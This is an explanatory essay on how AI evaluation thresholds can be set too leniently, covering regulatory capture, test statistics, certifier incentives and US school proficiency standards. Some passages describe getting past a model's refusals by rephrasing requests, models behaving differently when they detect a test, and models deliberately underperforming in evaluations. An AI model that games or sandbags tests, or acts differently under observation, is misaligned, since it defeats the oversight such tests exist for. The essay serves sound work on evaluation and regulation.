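# How regulators can set AI evaluation thresholds that are too easy to pass

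## What evaluation-based regulation is and why a regulator might want an easy test

Evaluation-based regulation makes a legal consequence depend on how a product performs in a test. Governments have long used it outside computing. A car maker must put a new model through an emissions test before selling it, and bank supervisors simulate a crisis to see which banks would run short of capital. In recent years several governments have written similar rules for artificial intelligence. Whoever writes such a rule also decides, directly or by delegation, how hard the test is, and can make it so easy that nearly every product passes, including products that lack the quality the rule is meant to ensure.

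### How a test result becomes a legal consequence

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the company's safety procedures. Where no rule applies, the developer decides how to respond to the result, for example by adding safeguards, disclosing the problem or postponing the release. Under evaluation-based regulation, the developer no longer makes that decision alone.

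An invented example shows the parts of such a rule. A company has trained Larch, a language model (a program that produces text and computer code on request), and wants to sell it in a country whose government fears that such models will help criminals break into computer networks. The rule there has five parts:

- The property to be secured is that a model on sale gives intruders no working help.
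- The test consists of 1,000 requests for help with break-ins, which testers put to the model.
- The pass mark, meaning the score a product must reach to satisfy the rule, is 900 refusals. In education the usual term is "cut score".
- Only models above a certain size must take the test. A value of this sort is a scope threshold: the size, computing power or revenue above which a rule applies at all.
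- A developer whose model fails may not release it.

A threshold is any value in a rule at which a legal consequence changes, so the 900 refusals and the size limit are both thresholds. The regulator can run the test itself or leave it to the developer, a contractor or an independent verification organization, which is a private body that the state designates to assess AI systems, as in California's SB 813.

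Larch refuses 960 requests and goes on sale. A university team then rewrites the same requests as questions from a network engineer, tries each one several times, and gets working help with most of them. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, and the official testers made very little. The threshold is easy because Larch passed without having the property being tested, and other models like it would pass too.

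The pass rate alone would not have revealed this. If every model on the market really did refuse to help intruders, every model would pass and nothing would be wrong. To tell the two situations apart, others need to compare the threshold with a measurement that whoever set it does not control. The university team provided that measurement here.

### Cheating, test-aware models and easy tests

People often confuse the different reasons a pass can mean little. The developer may game the test, for example by obtaining the 1,000 requests and training Larch to refuse exactly those. Or Larch may behave differently when it detects a test. Evaluators worry about this. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to observe them without the models noticing. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research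 was more reassuring, telling NPR that fairly strong evidence now shows current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal.

A company doesn't have to cheat to pass an easy test. It submits the same Larch it will sell, and Larch behaves under test as it does elsewhere, but the pass is still nearly worthless because the regulator chose crude requests or a low pass mark. Secret questions and better detection help against cheating, but to fix an easy test, the regulator has to choose a harder one. A regulator that publishes all its questions in advance, knowing that developers will train on them, has also chosen an easy test.

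### Industry influence

Most of what scholars know about why regulators are lenient comes from older industries, and the usual starting point is the work of the Chicago economist George Stigler. His 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is designed and run mainly for its benefit. Producers can organise more easily than consumers. They are few, well informed and have a lot at stake, so they can bear the cost of lobbying and financing campaigns, whereas consumers are many and each loses little. According to ProMarket's (2021) account of the theory, there is little doubt that producers win.

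One of Stigler's own examples of a threshold is the limit that American states set on the size and weight of trucks. By the early 1930s every state had such limits, and they varied widely. Stigler found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways carried freight mostly over long distances (on which trucks competed poorly), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these features accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways more directly. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. However, the variation Stigler explained can't all be attributed to lobbying, because part of it reflects road quality, which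 is a legitimate reason for a weight limit.

This theory is hard to apply to easy tests, because Stigler expected industries to want strict rules that keep out new competitors. Larch's developer, if it is large, might welcome an expensive test that smaller rivals cannot afford. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which organised firms get a rule weakened in its wording, application or enforcement. They think most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades are corrosive. Industry influence can therefore push a pass mark up or down, and evidence that developers lobbied over a test does not show which way they pushed.

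Scholars call the general phenomenon regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in that article. Broadly, it means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees through interest, dependence or shared outlook, even without bribery. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI policy in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, where they list gaps in expertise, movement of staff between government and industry, and the power to set the agenda. De Chiara and Schwarz's formal model in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* shows how a firm may do better by being known to hire friendly ex-regulators than by paying bribes. Everyone can see the reward, so no one needs to make an agreement. The model does not measure how often this happens.

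### Motives that need no lobbying

Regulators also depend on the industry they oversee. Pagliari (2012), in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, describes how supervisors of fast-moving markets need constant contact with firms to understand the risks, but this contact can lead them to favour those firms. Independent AI testers already depend heavily on developers. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release instead of the agreed five. A voluntary standard in the field says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The evaluation nonprofit METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Both are private groups with no power to block a release. A regulator could demand more time by law,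 but it would probably have to recruit from the same few dozen organisations, whose experts have often worked with or for the developers.

A simpler reason for an easy test is that the regulator wants to show success. Suppose ministers ask the regulator every year what share of models on the market meets the safety standard. Lowering the pass mark improves that figure immediately and with little effort, whereas making models safer takes years and is mostly outside the regulator's control. A regulator is most tempted to lower the mark when it both sets the test and is accountable for the results.

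A regulator may also fear the consequences of publishing a failure. If hospitals and ministries already use Larch, failing it means removing it from them. In a real example from banking, Japanese authorities let major banks meet their core capital requirements largely with deferred tax assets for about a decade from the mid-1990s. These assets are expected future tax savings, which are no use in a crisis if the bank never returns to profit. The political economist Andrew Walter, writing in the collection that Pagliari edited, reports that foreign critics thought an insolvent banking sector controlled policymakers, while Japanese officials considered the policy a necessary response to a collapsed economic bubble when voters would not accept a public rescue. Walter does not choose between these views, and he notes that Western governments later found themselves in much the same position.

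Competition between jurisdictions influences politicians first. Clive Briault, a former managing director at Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), recalls in the same book that the law required the FSA to consider the country's competitive position. Its first chairman, Howard Davies, said that members of Parliament attacked him for over-intrusive regulation every time he appeared before them, and that banks hardly had to lobby because politicians argued for them unprompted. Walter adds that leniency could spread, because if banks elsewhere see European governments weakening an international capital standard, they will press their own governments to do the same. An AI regulator could be swayed by the same argument if it expects Larch's developer to launch in a neighboring jurisdiction instead.

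Even a regulator with no motive to prefer an easy test may adopt one, because agencies that lack capacity tend to use the test they can run, whatever it measures. Before the crisis of 1997, South Korea's finance ministry assigned one person to supervise all financial institutions other than banks. A lack of capacity may also be deliberate. In the United States, according to Walter, legislators commonly kept supervisory agencies short of money as a tactic. For AI, the science regulators need is also lacking. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively.

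### Box-ticking

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, has studied what happens when checking drifts towards whatever is easy to check. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he observed that auditing had spread in Britain and North America since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He traced the spread to political demands for accountability and control. The book's subtitle is *Rituals of Verification*, and a ritual in this sense is a check that reassures people whether or not it finds anything out. Organisations had to make their systems auditable, and practitioners came to speak of a "box-ticking" approach. According to a summary of the research for the REF, the British government's assessment of university research, easily auditable risks received more attention than difficult and complex ones. Even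 Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, acknowledges that Power's vocabulary caught on far outside accounting.

Box-ticking is compliance that produces the required document or score without the result the rule was written for. Larch's certificate of 960 refusals is an example. Box-ticking can also be useful to the regulated industry. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek abolition of the new federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission served the railways. Carpenter and Moss rightly object that it records what one man with a stake in the matter expected, and is not direct evidence of what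 the commission then did.

### Error, trade-off or leniency

A regulator can set an easy threshold through honest error, a defensible trade-off or deliberate leniency. Suppose the pass mark is 900 refusals. It would be an honest error if nobody had yet found that polite rephrasing gets round a model's refusals. It would be a trade-off if the regulator knew this but judged that a harder test would take two years to build, said so publicly and set a date for review. It would be leniency if the regulator's advisers had proposed including rephrased requests and the regulator quietly dropped them after developers complained. The pass mark is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

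What the setter knew at the time matters most, but it is easy to misjudge in hindsight. Briault argues that British regulation before the 2008 financial crisis suffered from "collective intellectual failure": regulators, politicians and bankers shared the same mistaken beliefs. He doubts that regulators would have acted differently without political pressure. He had been a senior official in that regulatory system, so this conclusion is convenient for him, but the signals at the time did conflict. In 2002 the investor Warren Buffett called derivatives financial weapons of mass destruction, while Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank, credited them with making the financial system more resilient. One warning that later proved correct does not show that the setter knew of a problem, but a measurement it had already received from its own staff or from several independent teams is much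 stronger evidence.

Expert advice is a second source of evidence about whether a regulator wanted an easy test. Setting a threshold below the one its experts recommended gives reason to suspect that it did, while setting a higher one partly allays that suspicion. Following the advice proves less, because the advisers may come from the industry or share its outlook. Departures from advice are easier to judge when the regulator has to explain them in writing. The law once required the FSA to do this when it rejected the advice of its statutory panels, and Briault regretted that Parliament later removed the duty.

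Who gained from the threshold is the easiest thing to establish, but on its own it is the weakest evidence of capture, because almost any rule benefits someone. Carpenter and Moss point out that an industry may gain by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They require three things to establish capture: an account of the public interest that others could dispute, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and action by the industry that was intended to cause the shift and plausibly caused much of it. They concede that such a high standard will miss some real cases. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his own chapter of the book, Carpenter judges that few studies have shown more than that decisions matched the industry's wishes.

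A regulator can be deliberately lenient without having been captured by industry. A ministry that wants good figures, for example, may set an easy test without any company asking for one. The reason for an easy threshold can also change over time, even if the threshold doesn't. A threshold that began as an honest error becomes harder to excuse each year it remains after an outside measure has shown it to be too low, although slow legislatures and inertia also keep bad rules in place.

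## How each part of a test can be set so that models pass

The pass mark is the most visible part of a test, but rule-writers control at least eleven other settings that affect how many models pass. They choose how hard the questions are, how many there are, whether a developer may retake the test, and whether a good score on one kind of harm can make up for a bad score on another. They decide how much work testers do to bring out a model's full abilities (elicitation), what testers compare the results with, and how much allowance to make for error. They also decide which models must take the test, how often the questions change, who runs the test, and what happens to a model that fails. Any of these settings can weaken a rule while the published pass mark stays the same.

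### What a pass is worth

A pass is valuable if it greatly lowers the chance that a model is unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. It needs three numbers: the share of all models that are unsafe (u), the share of unsafe models that pass (a) and the share of safe models that pass (b). The share of passing models that are unsafe is then:

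u × a / (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 200 of which are unsafe. A strict test passes 10% of the unsafe models and 90% of the safe ones. An easy test passes 90% of the unsafe models and 99% of the safe ones.

| | Strict test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass | 20 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Safe models that pass | 720 of 800 | 792 of 800 |
| Unsafe share of the models that pass | 2.7% | 18.5% |
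| Unsafe share of the models that fail | 69% | 71% |

Before any test, a buyer can estimate a 20% chance that a given model is unsafe. A pass on the strict test cuts this to 2.7%, but a pass on the easy test only cuts it to 18.5%. Under either test, roughly seven in ten models that fail are unsafe. A regulator with an easy test can therefore point to the models it blocked as evidence that the test works, and it will usually be right about those models, even though the test let 180 unsafe models go on sale.

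The strict test also blocks 80 safe models, compared with 8 for the easy test, and their developers have good reason to complain. Whether it is worth blocking 72 more safe models to catch 160 more unsafe ones depends on how much harm an unsafe model does.

### The pass mark and the difficulty of the questions

A rule may have no pass mark, which lets whoever runs the test decide afterwards what was good enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares AI rules in the European Union, China and the United States and concludes that no major framework says how often a system may fail. This overlooks the numerical pass marks in China's technical standard for generative AI, but it fairly describes many other rules. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl want regulators to set an acceptable failure rate for AI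 and publish it before testing.

Levy and Perl also want the regulator to define the range of inputs over which the number must hold, such as changes in phrasing or formatting. They cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes of this kind made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. Larch, which refused 960 requests, would drop below the pass mark of 900 if a tenth of its answers switched. A regulator that tests only one wording of each request therefore makes the test easier to pass without lowering the pass mark.

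Whether harder questions make a test harder to pass depends on what counts as a pass. Larch passes by refusing requests, so crude requests make its test easy. In tests that measure a dangerous ability, a model passes by failing the tasks, so harder tasks make passing easier. If the only task is to shut down a national power grid within an hour without human help, a regulator might clear every model on the market, including one that could guide a novice through an attack on a small clinic.

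### The number of questions, retakes and allowances for error

Short tests let some bad models through by luck. Alder, another invented model, gives working help with 12% of break-in requests, so it falls short of a 90% refusal standard. If testers draw 100 requests at random, Alder refuses at least 90 of them about one time in three. On 1,000 requests, it reaches 90% only about 3% of the time. Alder's true rate is two percentage points below the standard, and a score typically differs from the true rate by about three points on 100 requests and about one point on 1,000.

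Retakes make a lucky pass more likely. If Alder's developer may try the short test three times and keep the best result, the chance of a pass rises from one third to 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. With eight tries, it is 96%. With three tries at the long test, the chance is still below 10%. These figures assume that each attempt uses fresh questions and that the developer changes nothing between attempts.

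Developers have a fair case for retakes, because short tests are also unfair to good models. A model that fails on only 8% of requests deserves to pass, but it will miss the mark on a 100-question test about 18% of the time. The regulator can avoid both problems by setting a longer test, or by combining the results of all attempts instead of taking the best. But it can only count the attempts it knows about, and a developer could run the official test in private many times and submit whichever version of the model scored best. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that American drug regulators see clinical trials and their results at about the same time as the company does, partly because companies must register a drug before testing it on people. They list this visibility among the conditions that make drug approval workable, and warn that the most advanced AI does not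 meet all of them.

Because every score is uncertain, a regulator also has to decide whether that uncertainty should count for or against the developer. Suppose the standard is again 90% and the test has 100 questions. If the regulator fails a model only when it is 95% confident that the true rate is below 90%, then 85 refusals are enough to pass. If the developer must instead show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, the model needs 96. Alder would pass about 86% of the time under the first rule and less than 1% of the time under the second, although the stated standard is the same in both. With 1,000 questions, the pass marks are roughly 88% and 92%, so a regulator that wants a smaller allowance for uncertainty can use a longer test. A large allowance can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone, a central issue in the European road test for diesel emissions.

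A rule might demand a perfect score for the worst harms, but a model that gets one may still fail in use. If a model fails at a true rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A perfect score on 100 questions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%, and on 1,000 questions with 0.3%. If criminals sent Larch ten million requests a year, a failure rate of 0.3% would give them 30,000 useful answers.

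The same arithmetic shows that a limit can be too strict for anyone to check. Levy and Perl apply aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours to an automatic braking system for cars. By the rule of three, confirming that limit would take three billion hours without a failure. They propose Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. At the 99% confidence they suggest, its standard formula requires more than two billion billion trials. A regulator that adopted such a limit would in practice have to accept weaker evidence, and the limit's apparent strictness would hide this.

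All these calculations also assume that the test questions resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Levy and Perl's method measures accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. Attacks are the main concern for a model like Larch, and an attacker keeps trying different wordings to find one that works.

### Averages and comparisons

When a test uses a single average, a model can pass despite failing completely on one kind of harm. Suppose 900 of Larch's 1,000 requests concern office networks and 100 concern hospital equipment. A model that refuses every request about office networks and none about hospital equipment scores exactly 90% and passes. China's standard for generative AI services, which covers 31 types of risk, raises the same problem on a larger scale.

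Other ratings share this weakness. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on report cards for American health insurers. Reporting a simple average of members' scores encourages insurers to improve preventive care, which most members use, and to spend little on cancer care, which is costly and which few members need. Weighting by frequency has a similar effect. Levy and Perl take a braking system's failure rates under glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, multiply each by how often a car meets that condition, and add the results. If lenses are rarely scratched, the system could fail half the time with a scratched lens and still have a low total. They therefore also suggest a separate limit for each condition.

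Separate limits also make a model more likely to fail by chance. A model that has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent parts has only a 36% chance of passing all of them. The regulator then needs more questions in each part, or developers will demand allowances that bring the weakness back.

Regulators can also relax a standard by comparing new models with other products. Suppose a new model must be no worse than models already on sale. If those models help with 30% of break-in requests, Larch may do so too. The rule is weaker still if Larch only has to match the worst model on sale. It is also weaker if each new model may be up to two points worse than its predecessor, because five generations could then lose ten points without any of them failing. The argument for a relative standard is that blocking Larch achieves little if customers will use an equally dangerous rival instead.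 That argument is reasonable for the next product, but a relative standard makes any mistake about the first one permanent unless the regulator can also withdraw models already on sale.

### Elicitation and the assumptions behind a test

A score depends on the testers' effort as well as on the model. Suppose Larch refuses each request 96% of the time and the testers ask only once. If refusals vary at random between attempts, an intruder who repeats a request 20 times has a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of getting help at least once. The same model can therefore get very different scores depending on whether a rule specifies one attempt or 20. A rule can also limit the testers' time, their tools, or their access to versions of the model without safeguards.

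That elicitation was complete is one of several assumptions that testers often leave unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true before a reassuring result shows that an existing model is safe. Testers must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, brought out its full abilities, and chosen tasks that are good substitutes for the dangerous activities they could not safely or practically test. A substitute task is reassuring only if a model that fails it would also fail at the real activity. If testers ask a model to write an intrusion program from scratch, while criminals only need help adapting an existing one, the model's failure is weak evidence that it could not help them.

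Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that testers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. The testers would need to understand the threats as well as criminals do and have more access to the model than the public, including the ability to retrain it. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify the assumptions at present, because the model might deliberately underperform in the test or find methods that no human would think of. Using current results to predict the abilities of future models requires further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for someone to notice and stop.

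They want regulation to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and to stop high-risk development if the experts find the defence inadequate. They also acknowledge that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so the full proposal would halt much of the work it covers. A legislature could easily adopt the list of assumptions but drop the power to stop development. That would still help outsiders see what a test left out, but developers could comply by attaching a standard list of caveats to every pass.

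### Who takes the test, who runs it and what failing costs

A scope threshold can exempt a dangerous model from testing. If the rule covers only models above a certain size, Larch's developer can build a version just below the limit. Size is only a rough guide to danger, and so is training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model), which the European Union's rules use as a threshold. Over time, a fixed limit can cover more models as typical sizes grow, but it can also miss a growing number of dangerous ones as developers get the same abilities from smaller models.

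Testers who depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient. Dranove and Jin write that American car exhaust inspectors may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. Many local motor vehicle departments respond by testing the inspectors anonymously. An AI regulator could similarly send each approved auditor a model it already knows to be unsafe. Dranove and Jin doubt that competition between testers reliably helps, since it also lets sellers shop around for the most favourable result.

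The penalty for failing determines how seriously developers take the test. If Larch earns a million dollars a day and the only penalty is a single fine of $100,000, even a strict test will barely affect its release. Carpenter and Ezell describe a stronger arrangement, which they call approval regulation. The firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The regulator can insist on good testing methods because the firm cannot sell without its approval, and the firm tests more because the regulator usually demands more evidence than the firm would want for itself. By contrast, the 2023 American executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results but not to get approval.

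A heavier penalty may not make a rule stricter overall, because it also gives developers more to gain from easier settings elsewhere in the rule. A regulator that gains the power to ban models should therefore expect more pressure to relax its pass marks, allowances and retake rules.

### Why a certifier may reveal only that a product meets a minimum

Economists have shown that a certifier can have a commercial reason to reveal very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that can discover a product's quality and choose what to tell buyers. In the markets studied, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) describes the certifier as in effect charging for a test that gives the market no information.

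The result depends on several assumptions, which *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) sets out for models of this type. The seller knows the product's quality and buyers do not. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, given everything they have learned. The certifier announces in advance what it will disclose and charges the same fee whatever it finds.

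Suppose AI models are worth between $0 and $100 to a buyer, with values spread evenly across that range. The certifier gives a certificate to every model worth more than nothing. Buyers assume that a model without one is worthless, so every developer wants a certificate. A certified model sells for the average value of $50, and the certifier can charge each developer almost that much. If the certifier revealed exact values instead, its most profitable single fee would be $25, and only developers of the better half of models would pay it. The certifier would then earn an average of $12.50 across all developers, just over a quarter of what it earns by certifying every model.

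This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Pollrich and Strausz show that a monopoly certifier could earn the same profit with full disclosure if its fee varied with the certificate. Reformers proposed flat fees to stop credit rating agencies from inflating ratings, but in the model flat fees make a profit-seeking certifier less transparent. Lizzeri's model also treats quality as fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) shows that if producers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to improve it.

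Pass/fail certificates can also serve the public. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue that when testing is voluntary, such certificates may inform buyers best, because more firms take part if a mediocre result stays hidden. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. A regulator that can require developers to take a test does not need to attract them, so it has less reason to withhold the scores.

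Lizzeri's model is a poor guide to most public regulators, which do not usually seek profit and may ban a product that fails their tests instead of letting it sell for less. Buyers in the model are not deceived either, since they pay only the average value of a certified product. With Larch, the main victims would be people whose networks criminals attack, and they never agreed to any price. The model applies more directly to an independent verification organization funded by developers' fees, especially if the state has designated only one. Its most useful lesson for public regulators is that demand for a certificate does not show that the certificate means anything, because developers will want one if lacking it looks bad.

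Developers may also choose the test themselves. DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller who does not yet know the quality of a product, picks a test in private and may hide a bad result by claiming to have no result. Outsiders cannot tell whether the seller failed, took a different test or took no test. The seller sets the pass mark at the value buyers would assume if they saw no result, so any product worth more passes. This mark is too low to inform buyers well, because the weakest products that pass are worth hardly more than those that fail. A regulator could make passing more informative by requiring a higher minimum standard. In an extension of the model, sellers who have private reasons for confidence pick harder tests to set themselves apart, so a developer's choice of an easy test can be a warning sign.

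### Why a fixed test becomes easier as models improve

A legislature may take years to change a test, while developers release new models every few months. Scores on a fixed test tend to rise, and what the rise means depends on its cause. Suppose developers learn the style of the questions in the strict test above without making their models any safer. The share of unsafe models that pass might then climb from 10% to 90%, and the share of safe ones from 90% to 99%. The strict test would then be as easy to pass as the easy one, and 18.5% of the models that pass would be unsafe. Suppose instead that developers make models safer until only 2% are unsafe, and the test keeps its original accuracy. The overall pass rate still rises, from 74% to 88%, but only about 0.2% of the models that pass are unsafe.

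The same score can also mean more danger if models become more capable. A 90% pass mark permits 100 harmful answers on Larch's 1,000 questions. When models were weak, most of those answers might have been useless to a professional criminal. A later version with the same score could give 100 answers that each save the criminal a week's work. Other tests require a model to fail at dangerous tasks in order to pass. As models improve, more of them complete the tasks and fail the test, so a regulator that wants to keep approving models has to change the threshold or the tasks, which outsiders are more likely to notice.

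A benchmark, or standard test, is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first and fifth best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks with the error expected from a limited number of questions. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly or very highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

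The count of 29 is sensitive to how they estimate error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 400 questions count as 20. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although the ranking changed little. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula assumes less error when there are more questions. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions, too few to settle whether secrecy helps.

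Regulators need to know whether each model is good enough, but they don't need to rank the best ones. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news if the test is valid and models have mastered the task. A test that every leading model passes could still protect the public by stopping a careless newcomer. Saturation becomes a regulatory problem when unsafe models also get near-perfect scores.

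Replacing old questions is expensive. In *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), Esposito and Zhang treat a question as most informative when its difficulty is close to what the best models can do. Easy questions lose their value first as models improve, and only experts, who are scarce, can write good replacements. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a new question rises ever faster with its difficulty, and conclude that private test-makers will spend too little because they capture only part of the public benefit. Some of their evidence on the cost of experts comes from micro1, a commercial platform, and does not show what a regulator would pay. If they are broadly right, a government that funds a test only once should expect it to become easier to pass.

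Akhtar and colleagues advise test designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. A regulator could set a pass rate that triggers a review, but it should compare the results with a measurement it does not control before it changes the questions. If the models really have become safer, harder questions would only add costs for their developers.

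## School proficiency scores in the United States after 2002

For more than twenty years, American states have set their own pass marks in reading and mathematics, while the federal government has given regulators an outside measurement by testing samples of the states' students separately.

### The incentive in the No Child Left Behind Act

The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required states to test pupils every year in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. Every pupil had to be "proficient" in reading and mathematics by the end of the 2013–14 school year. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils faced growing penalties if they kept missing their yearly targets. At first they had to let pupils transfer to other schools, and they might eventually have to restructure. But Congress let each state choose its own test and decide what score counted as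 proficient.

A state could therefore raise its pass rate by teaching better or by lowering its standard for proficiency. A state with a strict standard would also have more of its schools penalised than a lenient state whose pupils read just as well. Peggy Carr, then an associate commissioner at the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), told Education Week in 2009 that she thought the law was meant to let states define proficiency, but that nobody had imagined their definitions would differ so much.

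### How NCES compared the pass marks

The outside measurement is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government has run since 1969. It tests samples of pupils and reports results for states and some large cities on a scale from 0 to 500. Schools face no penalty for a poor NAEP result, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. NAEP's own levels are Basic, Proficient and Advanced.

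The simplest comparison is to subtract a state's proficiency rate on NAEP from the rate on its own test. Paul Peterson and Frederick Hess did this for 2005 in Education Next's *Keeping an Eye on State Standards*. In fourth-grade mathematics, South Carolina rated 41% of its pupils proficient, while 36% were proficient on NAEP, a gap of 5 points compared with an average of 31. This method identifies lenient states, but it doesn't show what score a state requires for proficiency.

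NCES developed a method that does. Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, illustrate it with a state where 70% of pupils pass the state's own test:

1. Researchers take the schools in the state's NAEP sample and find what share of their pupils passed the state test. Here it is 70%.
2. They use the NAEP results to estimate how scores are distributed among the state's pupils.
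3. They find the NAEP score that 70% of those pupils reached or exceeded. In the example it is 241, which becomes the "NAEP equivalent" of the state's pass mark.
4. They estimate the margin of error, since NAEP tests only a sample.

If a share p of pupils pass the state test and F(y) is the share who score below y on NAEP, the NAEP equivalent of the state's passing score is the y at which F(y) = 1 − p. The researchers don't have to match individual pupils' results on the two tests, but they do need every state to take NAEP. NCES explains in the study's technical notes that Congress requires this.

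The method assumes that both tests rank pupils in roughly the same order. NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011), an earlier edition, acknowledges that the calculation would work on any set of numbers, related or not. The researchers therefore check how well the result reproduces each school's pass rate, and flag a state if the error exceeds half of the variation between its schools. In 2005, the typical correlation between a school's pass rate on the state test and its average NAEP score was between 0.73 and 0.81, depending on grade and subject, which shows that the tests clearly overlapped but did not measure exactly the same thing.

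Converting a state's pass mark to an equivalent NAEP score cannot show why that equivalent changed. Suppose a state keeps its test and pass mark the same, but its teachers get better at preparing pupils for the test. The pass rate rises from 70% to 80% while NAEP scores stay the same. The pass mark has become easier in effect, because its equivalent is now the NAEP score that 80% of pupils reach, rather than 70%. That score is about 13 points lower if NAEP scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 points.

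### What the comparisons found between 2005 and 2009

NCES's *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2007) found that states set very different pass marks for proficiency. In fourth-grade reading, Mississippi's pass mark was equivalent to a NAEP score of 161 and Massachusetts's to 234. Mississippi rated 88% of its pupils proficient and Massachusetts 48%. NAEP's thresholds were 208 for Basic and 238 for Proficient, and 22 of the 32 states analyzed had pass marks below Basic even after allowing for error. The gap between the highest and lowest state pass marks ranged from 55 points in fourth-grade mathematics to about 80 in eighth-grade mathematics.

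States with low pass marks reported high pass rates, but this is partly a result of the method, which calculates each pass mark's NAEP equivalent from the state's pass rate. The weak correlation between states' pass marks and their average NAEP scores, which was never higher than 0.27, is better evidence that the marks were arbitrary.

The incentive affected states differently. Missouri's passing mark in eighth-grade mathematics was equivalent to a NAEP score of 311, well above NAEP Proficient at 299, and only 15% of its pupils passed. South Carolina's was equivalent to 305. Both states faced the same deadline and penalties as Tennessee, whose passing mark was equivalent to 230.

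NCES compared states' standards in 2005 and 2007 to find out whether states were lowering them. According to Education Week, it found at least 26 instances in which a state's standards had become less rigorous and 12 in which they had become more stringent. Among states that changed their testing systems, the tests became less rigorous nearly half the time. Most states had not lowered their standards, and Education Week corrected an earlier report that a majority had.

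Mark Schneider, who had led NCES until 2008, told the newspaper that, as 2014 approached, many states were changing their pass marks so that more pupils would pass. That accusation does not appear in the NCES study, and other explanations fit some of the cases. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, said that most states had not changed their pass marks, and that results were rising faster on one test than on the other. The figures for eighth-grade mathematics partly support him. The equivalent fell in 16 states and rose in four. At most 18 states had changed their testing systems in any one grade and subject, so at least two of those 20 shifts happened without such a change.

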